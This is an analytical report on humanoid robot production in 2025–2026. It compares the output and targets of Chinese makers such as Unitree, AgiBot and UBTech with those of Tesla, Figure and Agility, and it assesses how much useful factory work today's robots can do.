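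Professional forecasters keep underestimating this industry, but missing the jump from a few thousand robots to tens of thousands doesn't show that they will also miss a jump to millions. Even IDC's forecast for 2030, the highest in the table, comes to about 62,500 robots a month. None of these forecasts allows for superhuman AI running the factories, so they are a guide to ordinary commercial growth and can't be used to predict what would happen in the scenarios.

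### The baseline for late 2026

A reasonable central estimate for 2025 is 16,000 humanoids, or about 1,300 a month, with a range of 13,000 to 18,000. Output has grown so much since then that any calculation starting in late 2026 should use Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter of that year, which is 16,000, or about 5,300 a month.

If the other firms' counts grew as fast as Counterpoint's, their first-half totals imply third-quarter rates of about 4,600 robots a month for Smart Analytics Global, 6,100 for IDC and 10,000 for the Committee of 100. The last figure is worth keeping as a high case, although the Committee's method is unknown. The highest estimate is 1.1 doublings above the lowest. At the observed doubling time of 6.3 months, choosing the wrong one would shift the projected date of any production target by about seven months.

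## What do the Chinese humanoid makers build, and what have they announced?

AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, all Chinese, were the only companies to ship more than 1,000 humanoids each in 2025, according to Omdia. 鈴木's *中国ヒューマノイドロボット産業の最新動向* (2026), a survey for the Japanese prefecture of Aichi, lists their 2026 targets as more than 10,000 robots at AgiBot, 10,000–20,000 at Unitree and 10,000 at UBTech. AgiBot has already passed its target, and Unitree should reach the lower part of its range. UBTech will almost certainly fall short, although it now has a factory designed to make that many.

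### Unitree

Unitree, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, first became known for its robot dogs. From 2023 to 2025 it sold 33,294 robot dogs and 5,632 humanoids, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and nearly all of the humanoid sales came in 2025. The research firms' counts for the first half of 2026 range from 5,000 to 7,000 humanoids, or roughly 830 to 1,170 a month.

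Unitree at one point put its 2025 output at over 6,500 humanoids (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), but its listing prospectus gives 5,716. The higher figure may include wheeled robots, which the prospectus leaves out of its shipment count.

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) in 2023 to about 166,000 yuan in 2025, going by the 2025 revenue in 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*. The cost of making one fell much less. Part of the price drop reflects a shift to smaller robots, since the 2023 average comes from just five full-size machines and the smaller G1, launched in May 2024, soon became Unitree's main model. Unitree's gross margin on humanoids (the share of the price left after production costs) also fell from 88% to 63%, according to 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. Together, these figures imply that an average humanoid cost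 Unitree about 73,000 yuan to make in 2023 and 61,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) in 2025, a drop of only about 16% even though the robots had become smaller.

Unitree has no fixed design capacity because, according to its prospectus, it moves workers between production lines as orders require. It rents all its buildings, and by September 2025 it had spent only about 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) on the machinery it owned. In the first nine months of 2025 it built 21,122 robot dogs and 3,701 humanoids. With this setup, it can raise humanoid output fairly quickly by hiring people, renting floor space or moving staff over from the dogs, as long as it can get the parts.

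In August 2026 Unitree raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) by listing in Shanghai. TrendForce reports that Unitree's investment plan aims for 75,000 humanoids and about 115,000 robot dogs a year, and eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that the plan covers the next five years. To reach the humanoid target in that time, Unitree's shipments would have to double 3.8 times from their 2025 level, or once every 16 months, which is much slower than the industry's recent growth.

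The factory is a small part of Unitree's spending plan, with a budget of 624 million yuan against 2 billion for AI models, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Prices Shanghai IPO, Valuing Chinese Robot Maker at USD9 Billion*. If that budget covers the whole increase in capacity, adding capacity for one more robot a year would cost about 3,300 yuan, or less than $500, so final assembly seems cheap to expand. Unitree had enough cash at the end of September to pay for almost twelve such factories, so if its output stays below 75,000 a year, the likely reason is a shortage of parts or buyers.

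Unitree's third-quarter revenue rose 70% from a year earlier, but its net profit fell 17%, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Over the first nine months, revenue rose 56%, while monthly humanoid shipments appear to have at least doubled. Lower prices probably explain much of why revenue grew more slowly than shipments, though weaker sales of robot dogs would have the same effect.

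Unitree's inventory rose 177% to 1.02 billion yuan. At its reported margins, that would cover about eleven months of sales at this year's average pace. Gasgoo takes the increase as a sign that Unitree is stockpiling parts for coming orders, but unsold robots would also raise the total.

### AgiBot

AgiBot, founded in Shanghai by former employees of the telecoms company Huawei, shipped 5,168 humanoids in 2025. It publicises every 5,000th robot, and the dates show how fast it builds them. 鈴木 gives the dates for the 5,000th and 10,000th robots, Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) gives the date for the 15,000th, and Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026) gives the date for the 20,000th.

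| Robots made in total | Date | Days since last milestone | Implied robots a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 December 2025 | | |
| 10,000 | 30 March 2026 | 112 | 1,360 |
| 15,000 | 28 June 2026 | 90 | 1,690 |
| 20,000 | 24 September 2026 | 88 | 1,730 |

AgiBot's monthly production rate rose by about a quarter in the spring, though some of that may be recovery from the Lunar New Year holiday, and by only 2% in the summer. The last date is for a delivery, so AgiBot may have finished that robot a little earlier. If it finished a week earlier, the summer rate would be about 1,880 a month, only 11% above the spring rate.

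AgiBot's milestones look reliable, because they imply that it made about 9,100 robots in the first half of 2026, between the research firms' counts of 8,400 and 9,700 shipments. On the same basis, it made about 5,200 in the third quarter, a third of the world total that Counterpoint reported. Its share was 43% in the first half, so most of the industry's growth over the summer came from other makers.

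It is unclear whether AgiBot slowed because its lines were full or because orders slowed. Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026) mentions a "10,000-unit production capacity". If that is a yearly figure, AgiBot is already making twice as many robots, so the figure is probably out of date or covers only some of the lines.

Demand has at least kept AgiBot's income per robot steady. Its revenue was nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Both work out to about 200,000 yuan ($30,000) per robot shipped, including any income from services. Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot is aiming for more than 10 billion yuan of revenue by 2027. At the same income per robot, it would have to ship about 50,000 robots a year,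 or 4,000 a month, more than twice its present rate.

### UBTech and the smaller makers

UBTech, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong since 2023, makes larger and much more expensive robots than Unitree, mainly for factories. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about 760,000 yuan ($109,000) each, or four and a half times Unitree's average price. In the first half of 2026 it sold 921 more at about 640,000 yuan each. Unlike Unitree, UBTech has reportedly lost money for years (eWeek).

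On 12 September 2026 UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, with a nameplate capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that one robot leaves the line every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about 210 eight-hour shifts, so the nameplate figure seems to assume a single shift a day. Running round the clock, the line could in theory make around 50,000 a year.

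For now, sales are a tighter limit than production capacity. Counterpoint reports that UBTech's managers raised their 2026 guidance for the Walker S series, its main factory robots, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. To reach that, UBTech would have to sell over 4,000 in the second half of the year, more than four times as many as in the first. But it has beaten a target before. According to zhangxinyue (2025), its chief executive planned in August 2025 to deliver more than 500 industrial humanoids that year. UBTech delivered over 500 of the Walker S2 alone.

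UBTech also sold about 15,200 smaller humanoids in the first half of 2026. Adding them to IDC's figure for Chinese makers gives roughly 39,000, close to the Committee of 100's unexplained 40,000. The committee may have counted small robots that the research firms leave out. If so, its high baseline of 10,000 robots a month includes many that would be little use in a factory.

Galbot, based in Beijing, shipped over 1,100 humanoids in the first half, many of them for shops and pharmacies. Its wheeled S1, launched in January, can carry 50 kilograms, and the battery maker CATL has tested it on production lines. Leju shipped 650, although in March it had opened a plant in Guangdong province with capacity for 10,000 a year. Counterpoint ranked Leju fifth, so Fourier, EngineAI and the electric carmaker XPeng must each have shipped fewer than 650. EngineAI sells a basic full-size humanoid for 180,000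 yuan ($26,600), less than a third of what UBTech earns per full-size robot.

PrimeBOT, which makes small "personal" robots priced from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), has ramped up production the fastest so far. It finished its 5,000th robot by 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th by 8 November (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). A full month at that rate would yield nearly 11,000 robots, twice the whole industry's monthly shipments in the third quarter. Two weeks is a short period, and PrimeBOT may have been using stockpiled parts. Still, the pace suggests that assembling simple humanoids by the thousand is not especially difficult once the parts are available.

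### How the makers raise output

Unitree makes its robots easier to build by using common components in its robot dogs and humanoids. It designs and makes the key components itself, including motors and reducers, and pays outside firms for routine work such as circuit-board assembly, injection moulding and motor winding. This outsourced work came to less than 4% of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2025.

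Other makers rely more on established manufacturers. LY iTech, a large supplier of phone components, assembles humanoids at a plant in Beijing. Leju set up its Guangdong plant as a joint venture with Dongfang Precision, a machinery company. Such partners already have buildings, trained workers and purchasing departments, which a young robot company would otherwise need years to acquire.

Nearby suppliers help too. An executive at one Shenzhen robot maker said over 90% of its key parts come from within China, according to Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Unitree's five largest suppliers accounted for 22% of its purchases in the first nine months of 2025, so it probably doesn't depend heavily on any one supplier, at least at today's volumes.

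The state has also supported the industry. In November 2023 the industry ministry set an official goal of mass-producing humanoids by 2025. In June 2026 several ministries started a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces, and a state insurer covered one of AgiBot's export projects. When Unitree listed, the national social security fund and the investment arms of a state oil company, power grid and telecoms company together bought about 549 million yuan of shares, or 9% of the offering, according to the allotment notice in China Securities Journal (2026). Private money matters more to Unitree overall, and the company sold the rest of the offering without difficulty.

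The Chinese government's timetable for humanoids is slower than the makers'. Its five-year plan for 2026–2030 treats AI-powered robots as a core industry, and ministries and provinces have to write matching plans. But the government expects humanoids to become commercial only towards the end of that period, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The IFR doesn't expect mass adoption in factories or homes in the near or medium term, though as the trade body for industrial robots, it has some interest in that view.

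### Are there too many factories?

In late 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that too many companies were making similar humanoids. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* that the government was worried about a bubble because commercial use lagged so far behind investment. According to 鈴木, investors put about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) into Chinese robotics in the first nine months of 2025. That figure covers all kinds of robots, but it is about sixteen times what IDC estimates the world spent on humanoids that year.

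The capacity figures support the warning for the smaller makers. UBTech's and Leju's new plants can together make 20,000 robots a year, but in the first half of 2026 the two companies sold full-size UBTech models and Leju humanoids at a combined rate of about 3,100 a year. The comparison isn't yet fair, because one plant opened in March and the other in September. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026 if it got enough orders, but it had about 1,000 orders and had made only a few hundred robots. AgiBot and Unitree show much less sign of idle capacity, apart from Unitree's inventory.

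Spare capacity is bad for these companies' investors, but it would help meet a sudden rise in demand. If UBTech and Leju ran their new plants at full capacity, they would add about 1,400 robots a month. That would raise world output by roughly a quarter without another factory, which is only a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

A more serious worry is that some of the demand is artificial. Morgan Stanley found that Chinese humanoid orders exceeded 2 billion yuan in 2025 and that state-owned companies placed many of them, for places such as power plants and data centres. Some of the state groups that bought Unitree's shares are in the same lines of business as these customers, and the allotment notice describes them as companies with existing or hoped-for business ties to Unitree. Unitree has also joined the investment firm Sequoia China in funding young robotics companies, which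 might spend some of the money on Unitree's robots. These links make circular orders possible, but there is no direct evidence that any have been placed.

For Unitree, at least, state or circular buying is unlikely to explain most sales. Its five largest customers accounted for only about 11% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and 44% of its main revenue that year came from abroad. The bigger weakness is its reliance on research and education, which provided 74% of its humanoid revenue in those nine months, compared with only 9% from industry. Universities may be genuine customers but have no use for a thousand robots each.

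The makers reply that demand is real and will grow as prices fall. Matrix says its customers include coffee chains and hotels, and it expects a very large market for household chores. AgiBot told Global Times that its figures show it can build robots steadily at scale and put them to work. It is also testing a measure of useful robot working hours at a few sites, which would be much better evidence than shipments if AgiBot published the results. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects major advances in robot AI by 2027 or 2028. If he is right, the makers will have had good reason to build plants that are now half empty. But Chibo Tang, an investor at Gobi Partners, says the companies can't really move into mass production without large-scale demand.

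So far the leading makers have mostly set targets they could reach, which makes their announcements more credible than those of companies that promise a hundredfold increase. It also means that none has announced anything near a million robots a month. Unitree's goal of 75,000 a year, the largest in the table, comes to 6,250 a month.

| Maker | Target | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
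| UBTech | More than 500 industrial humanoids | 2025 | Met, with the Walker S2 alone |
| AgiBot | More than 10,000 robots | 2026 | Met by about mid-July |
| Unitree | 10,000–20,000 humanoids | 2026 | 5,000–7,000 shipped in the first half |
| UBTech | 5,000 Walker S robots | 2026 | At most 921 sold in the first half |
| Matrix Robotics | Able to deliver 5,000 robots | 2026 | A few hundred made by June |
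| AgiBot | Revenue above 10 billion yuan | 2027 | Nearly 2 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Unitree | 75,000 humanoids a year | About 2031 | 5,511 shipped in 2025 |

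## What have Tesla, Figure and other makers outside China built, against what they announced?

The American carmaker Tesla has announced far higher production targets than any leading Chinese maker. It plans to build 1 million of its Optimus humanoids a year in Fremont, California, and another 10 million a year in Texas. Together the two plants would make about 917,000 robots a month, close to the million in *AI 2027*. Tesla's latest reported output, for August 2026, is several hundred a week. Figure and Agility, two American companies that make only humanoids, have much smaller targets but are also producing far fewer robots than they planned.

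### Tesla

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that the company would make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped about 150. Counterpoint's higher figure of about 800 is less than a sixth of the prediction.

Tesla has kept closer to its dates for the factory. In October 2025 it planned to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The following January Musk said Tesla would stop making its flagship cars, the Model S and Model X, to clear space for Optimus in Fremont. Tesla ended production of both cars in early May and moved their workers and engineers to the robot programme, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). In July Tesla was still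 installing the robot lines. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives no capacity for either robot plant, and a note under the table of factories reads "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate".

The only output figures come from the technology news site The Information. Lambert writes that it reported Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, Tesla was making 1,300 to 2,200 robots a month, about as many as AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker. Some of these may have been trial builds, because Tesla did not announce the start of production until October.

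Tesla uses most of these robots itself, for testing, training and data collection, so shipment counts could easily miss them. If Counterpoint's third-quarter baseline of 5,300 a month leaves out all of Tesla's robots, the true world figure would be between 6,600 and 7,500 a month, higher by a third to half of a doubling.

On 21 October Tesla told investors that Optimus production had begun. It described Fremont as being in "Early Ramp" but gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The omission looks deliberate, since in July Tesla had published expected capacities for battery and lithium plants at the same stage. On the earnings call, Musk said Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line that could make a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", as Owens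 (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

A million robots a year is about 20,000 a week, or fifty times Tesla's output of roughly 400 a week in August 2026. To reach that rate by October 2027, the earliest date that Musk's estimate allows, Tesla would have to double its output 5.6 times, or once every two and a half months. Its output grew faster than that between the second quarter and August, rising about tenfold, but it started from a few dozen robots a week. The industry as a whole has been doubling its shipments about every six months.

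In early December, Musk again estimated that Optimus would reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that, as of 6 December, Musk had still not said how many robots that meant.

Tesla also expects to make its first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Before then it wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for what it calls the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and generate training data. At 400 a week, building that many would take six months to a year. Tesla could therefore keep the production line running through much of 2027 without outside buyers, so a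 lack of shipments during that time would be weak evidence that it was making few robots.

The Texas plant is much further off. Tesla plans to build Optimus 4 there, the successor to the robot now in production, and is aiming for 10 million a year, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of the July earnings call. Construction of the building was well under way that month. But Tesla's August rate of output would have to double about nine times to reach 10 million a year, and Tesla has not yet shown that it can reach the first million.

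### Figure

Figure, a Californian start-up, announced its BotQ factory in March 2025, as The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025) records. The first line was to have a nameplate capacity of 12,000 humanoids a year. When Figure introduced its current model, Figure 03, it added a goal of 100,000 robots over four years. Even at full capacity, the first line would make only 48,000 in that time.

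By April 2026 the factory had delivered over 350 Figure 03s. Figure said it had gone from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had demonstrated the pace it needed to meet its production targets. But at one robot an hour, the factory would build 8,760 robots if it ran nonstop for a year, well short of 12,000.

Figure's output since then has been much lower. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Adcock, the chief executive, said at a company meeting in early November that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03. That means about 650 robots in six or seven months, or roughly 100 a month, a tenth of nameplate capacity. Figure may have built the 1,000th some time before the meeting, which would make the rate somewhat higher. One robot an hour for eight hours a day, five days a week, would be about 170 a month, so Figure does not seem to have sustained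 the hourly pace even during ordinary working hours.

It is unclear whether Figure could have built more robots. It has over $2 billion in cash, and a Figure 03 costs 90% less than the previous model, so money probably isn't the limit. Many of the robots go to its own researchers or collect training data, and these teams may be able to use only a limited number. Figure has also finished designing its next model, Figure 04, which Adcock compares to the first iPhone, so it has little reason to stockpile the current one.

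### Agility and the smaller Western makers

Agility makes Digit, a humanoid for moving boxes and bins in warehouses and factories. In July 2024 its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was still working out where to place the handful of robots available, Fortune (2024) reported. Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility's RoboFab plant makes 150 to 500 robots a year, which is 1.5% to 5% of the design capacity of 10,000 reported by I-Connect007.

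The company's accounts suggest that a lack of paying customers explains much of the gap. Agility's revenue in 2025 was about $1.8 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $174,362, with no robot sales, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility expects to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month. At that price, its half-year revenue would cover six months' rent on three or four robots. This suggests that customers were paying for very few Digits, though more may have been in use, since present customers may pay less and some may be testing robots for free.

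GeekWire reports that Agility has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 Digit 5 robots over three years, with payment dependent on Agility meeting certain milestones. The buyer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to the company. Even if the order is filled completely, it would use about 3% of RoboFab's capacity each year.

Agility's own forecast also appears to fall short of RoboFab's nameplate capacity of 10,000 robots a year. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company projected about 800 Digit 5s in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035, according to The Robot Report. These figures seem to refer to robots in service. If so, the fleet in 2030 would be smaller than one year's output at nameplate capacity, and Agility would add an average of at most 3,600 robots a year between 2030 and 2035, apart from replacements. Agility could still be useful in a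 sudden build-up if the plant can expand to 10,000 a year, but no one has tested whether it can.

The other well-known Western makers are 1X, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, which the South Korean carmaker Hyundai owns. IDC's worldwide figures leave roughly 1,250 humanoids for makers outside China in the first half of 2026. Even if these three companies had made all of them, they would have shipped only about 210 a month between them, though they may have built more for their own use. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics is at least as far along as Tesla, despite Musk's claim that nobody is close. That judgement is about the robots and the problems still to solve, and it doesn't imply a similar production rate.

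### Why new lines run so far below capacity

A factory reaches its nameplate capacity only if every part arrives on time, fits and works. Car factories come closer to this because they can buy many parts from companies that have made them for decades. Musk said on an earnings call that Tesla could get wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its electric cars from existing suppliers, but that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", according to a transcript from AllMind. Tesla has had to make parts itself or find companies willing to develop them. Musk expects Optimus to be harder to scale up than any previous Tesla product, because everything in it is new.

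Figure had the same problem. It says in *BotQ*, its factory announcement, that it designed almost the whole robot from scratch, including the motors, sensors, battery pack and electronics, largely because it could not buy suitable modules. It also had to check hundreds of suppliers for the quality of their parts before it could speed up production. Tesla's suppliers have reportedly struggled to maintain quality as volumes rise, and workers have found misaligned parts on the assembly line. One bad supplier can hold up a line that is otherwise ready, because a factory can finish only as many robots as its scarcest part allows.

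Small defect rates also add up quickly in a machine with so many joints. Figure's supply plans imply about 30 actuators per robot. Suppose that each actuator has a 99.3% chance of working, which is the share of Figure's battery packs that pass their tests first time, and that nothing else in the robot ever fails. The chance that all 30 work is then

0.993³⁰ ≈ 0.81

so about one robot in five would need repair. To get 97% of robots through at the first attempt, each actuator would have to be 99.9% reliable. This is a simplification, since Figure tests its subassemblies before they go into a robot. But its reported first-pass yield, the share of finished robots that pass their final tests without rework, was just over 80% in April. Every robot that fails takes up technicians and test equipment that could have gone to the next one.

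Unfinished designs slow production further, because cheap, fast manufacturing depends on expensive tools made for one shape. Figure machined many parts of its previous model from solid metal, and some took more than a week on the machine. For Figure 03 it switched to moulds, dies and stamping, and those parts now take less than 20 seconds. The tools pay for themselves only if the factory makes many identical parts, so a company that expects to redesign a part must either wait or buy tools it may soon throw away. Tesla is in this position with Optimus. The robots it builds now are not the version it intends to sell, and Musk gave continuing design changes as a reason the line will need a year or longer to reach full speed.

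The hand seems to be the hardest part to finish. Musk said in October that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and that they can't heal as human skin does. A Tesla engineer added that the custom gears were not yet reliable enough. Better hands could also make robots harder to produce in volume. According to Koetsier, Figure's new hand has more actuators than an entire robot. If that robot is Figure 03, which has about 30, two such hands would add more than 60, and the factory would need about three times as many actuators to build the same number of robots.

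A sudden surge in demand could raise Agility's output fairly quickly, because its main shortage appears to be customers. It would help Tesla less, because Tesla already has the space, the money and a use for its first 10,000 to 20,000 robots, but still lacks a durable hand. Buyers in a hurry might accept robots that wear out early, but factories would then have to make spare parts too. If hands lasted a month, a fleet of 100,000 robots would need 200,000 new hands every month.

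### The case for taking Tesla's targets seriously

Tesla has missed production dates before and still gone on to make cars in very large numbers. In 2017 Musk promised 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year, and Tesla reached that rate about six months late, in mid-2018. In the four quarters to June 2026 it made 1.74 million cars, or about 33,500 a week, and by then it had delivered 9.7 million in all. The plan for Fremont is 20,000 robots a week, and a robot is a much smaller machine than a car.

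Tesla has also made commitments to Optimus that are hard to reverse. It dropped two car models to make room for the robot line and moved experienced production staff to it. Its capital spending more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, reaching $5.8 billion, though much of that went to other projects. It still had $43.5 billion in cash and investments. In October 2025 Musk expected to have the million-a-year line by the end of 2026, and most of it was in place two months before that deadline. *AI 2027* was nearly right to assume that Tesla would have built a large robot plant by 2027, but the large fleet it also assumed does not exist yet.

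The car record is less encouraging when it includes Tesla's newer models. Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y lines can make at least 2.1 million cars a year combined, and they ran at about 83% of that capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The Cybertruck line can make more than 125,000 a year, or about 31,000 a quarter. But Tesla made only 8,822 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y that quarter, including the last Model S and X cars, so the Cybertruck line ran at 28% of capacity at most. Tesla can install a line and fail to fill it if too few people want the product.

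Besides needing new suppliers, Optimus lacks the ready market that the Model 3 had. Customers ordered the Model 3 in large numbers before production began, and they already knew how they would use a car.

A million robots a year at Fremont seems achievable, but Musk's date for it does not deserve much confidence. Even if Tesla didn't reach 20,000 a week until October 2029, two years later than Musk's earliest date, its output would have doubled about every seven months since August 2026, close to the recent pace of the whole industry. There is much less evidence that Tesla can make 10 million a year in Texas, since no company has yet made even 100,000 humanoids in a year.

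| Announcement | Date | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: 5,000 Optimus robots | 2025 | End of 2025 | About 150 shipped (Omdia) or 800 counted (Counterpoint) |
| Tesla: a line for 1 million robots a year | October 2025 | End of 2026 | Mostly installed by October 2026 |
| Tesla: start of production on the first line | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Met by October 2026 |
| Tesla: a line capable of over 1,000 robots a week (internal aim) | Reported September 2026 | End of 2026 | Several hundred a week made in August |
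| Tesla: output of 1 million robots a year | October 2026 | October 2027, "maybe longer" | Early ramp, with no official count |
| Tesla: deliveries to outside customers | October 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Tesla: 10 million robots a year in Texas | July 2026 | No firm date | Plant under construction |
| Figure: a line for 12,000 robots a year | March 2025 | No firm date | About 100 robots a month from April to November 2026 |
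| Figure: 100,000 robots in total | 2025 | About 2029 | 1,000 Figure 03s by November 2026 |
| Agility: up to 10,000 robots a year at RoboFab | 2023 | No firm date | An estimated 150–500 a year |
| Agility: about 800 Digit 5s | 2026 | 2027 | First units due in the first half of 2027 |

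## How much useful work can today's humanoid robots do?

Depending on their abilities, a million humanoid robots could do almost no useful work or as much as two million people. The robots in *AI 2027* help build factories and then work in them, which takes a wide range of manual skills. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, recorded in Tesla (2026), Musk said that no humanoid could yet do "generalized tasks", meaning that none could do a job without programming after just being asked or shown a video. Musk expects Optimus to be the first that can, so he has a motive for playing down rivals, and he overstated his case when he called other companies' demonstrations pre-programmed or remote-controlled. But results from 2025 and 2026 support his main point. The robots with the best records each do one narrow job in a prepared workplace, often more slowly than a person.

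### Who buys humanoids, and for what

More than 70% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to Smart Analytics Global's figures in TechNode. This could still be consistent with Denain and Rivière's judgement in April that most purchases were not for productive use, because "commercial" is a broad category. The Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) lists commercial performances and entertainment first among the uses of AgiBot's robots, ahead of guided tours, shop work and manufacturing. A robot that dances at a shop opening is in commercial use, but its dancing is little evidence that it could help build a factory.

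IDC's 69% for research and education, performances and data collection suggests that the overlap is large. If IDC and Smart Analytics Global counted roughly the same robots, at least 39% must be in both firms' groups, since 70% and 69% add up to 139%. The overlap is probably mostly performing robots, plus some that people guide through tasks to record training data, which Smart Analytics Global may have classed as industrial.

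AgiBot's delivery plans support the same conclusion. Smart Analytics Global's 70% comes to about 13,400 robots. Even if all other makers' humanoids went to industrial or commercial users, AgiBot would have had to supply about 2,700 of the 13,400. But according to Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, AgiBot expected in June to deliver "more than 1,000" by the end of the year to chip plants, car-parts makers, warehouses and commercial services combined. That is about 7% of the robots it made in the first nine months. Unless this forecast was far too low, the 70% must include many robots that went elsewhere. In October, Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, still described most humanoids as being in labs and showrooms.

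Some manufacturers have announced much larger factory fleets. The Chinese carmaker BYD plans to deploy more than 20,000 of its own humanoids in its plants in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). BYD's fleet would equal more than half of the humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of the year. BYD was not among Counterpoint's five largest makers in the first half, although the count could have missed robots that BYD built for itself. The 20,000 are still a plan, with no reports yet of the robots at work.

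### What robots have done at work

Companies publish totals of hours and parts more readily than speeds or failure rates, so the record has large gaps.

| Robot and job | Work reported | Speed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech Walker S2: stacking boxes, checking quality | No total | 30–50% of a person's productivity | No figure |
| Figure 02: loading sheet metal at BMW | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | No figure, only a target | No figure |
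| Figure 03: sorting packages | About 200 hours on a livestream | Equal to a person, according to Figure | Some visible, no count |
| AgiBot G2: testing tablet computers | 64,828 tasks in 64 hours | About 275 tablets an hour, with no human figure | About 6 tasks |
| Agility Digit: moving warehouse bins | 100,000 bins | No figure | No figure |
| Aitu prototype: feeding cloth to sewing machines | Trials in several factories | 20–30% of a person's efficiency | No figure |

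UBTech's estimate of 30–50% comes from its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, in The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTech has little reason to understate its robots' performance, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. The estimate applies only to certain tasks, and a person has to change the robot's hand between some of them. *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that researches China, notes that the company's partnerships with large technology firms have not gone beyond pilots and concept tests.

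Figure's work at BMW's plant in South Carolina is better known, but it was very small. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that, according to BMW, a single robot was doing one limited chore. Two months earlier, Adcock had described a "fleet" performing end-to-end operations. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives a final total of 1,250 hours. That fits BMW's description, since it equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot.

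Those totals also give a rough estimate of speed. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, at an average of 150 seconds each. The target was 84 seconds. Some of the extra time probably went on testing or waiting for the line, so the robot may have met the target while it was working. Figure also aimed for over 99% accuracy and no human interventions, but it did not publish results for any of the three goals, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

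AgiBot has published the strongest evidence so far. At electronics manufacturer Longcheer's factory in Nanchang, its wheeled G2 robots take tablets off a conveyor, put them into testing machines and separate good ones from faulty ones. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in April 2026. In June, several G2s worked on a livestream for six days. AgiBot's release, AGIBOT (2026), gives a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about six failures in 64,828 tasks. In one of these, a robot lost contact with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked and a person had to step in.

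The trial took place in public on a customer's working line, so it is more convincing than an edited video. But neither company has said how many people would be needed to do the same work. Li Long, who manages Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that matching human speed while staying highly reliable was still the key problem.

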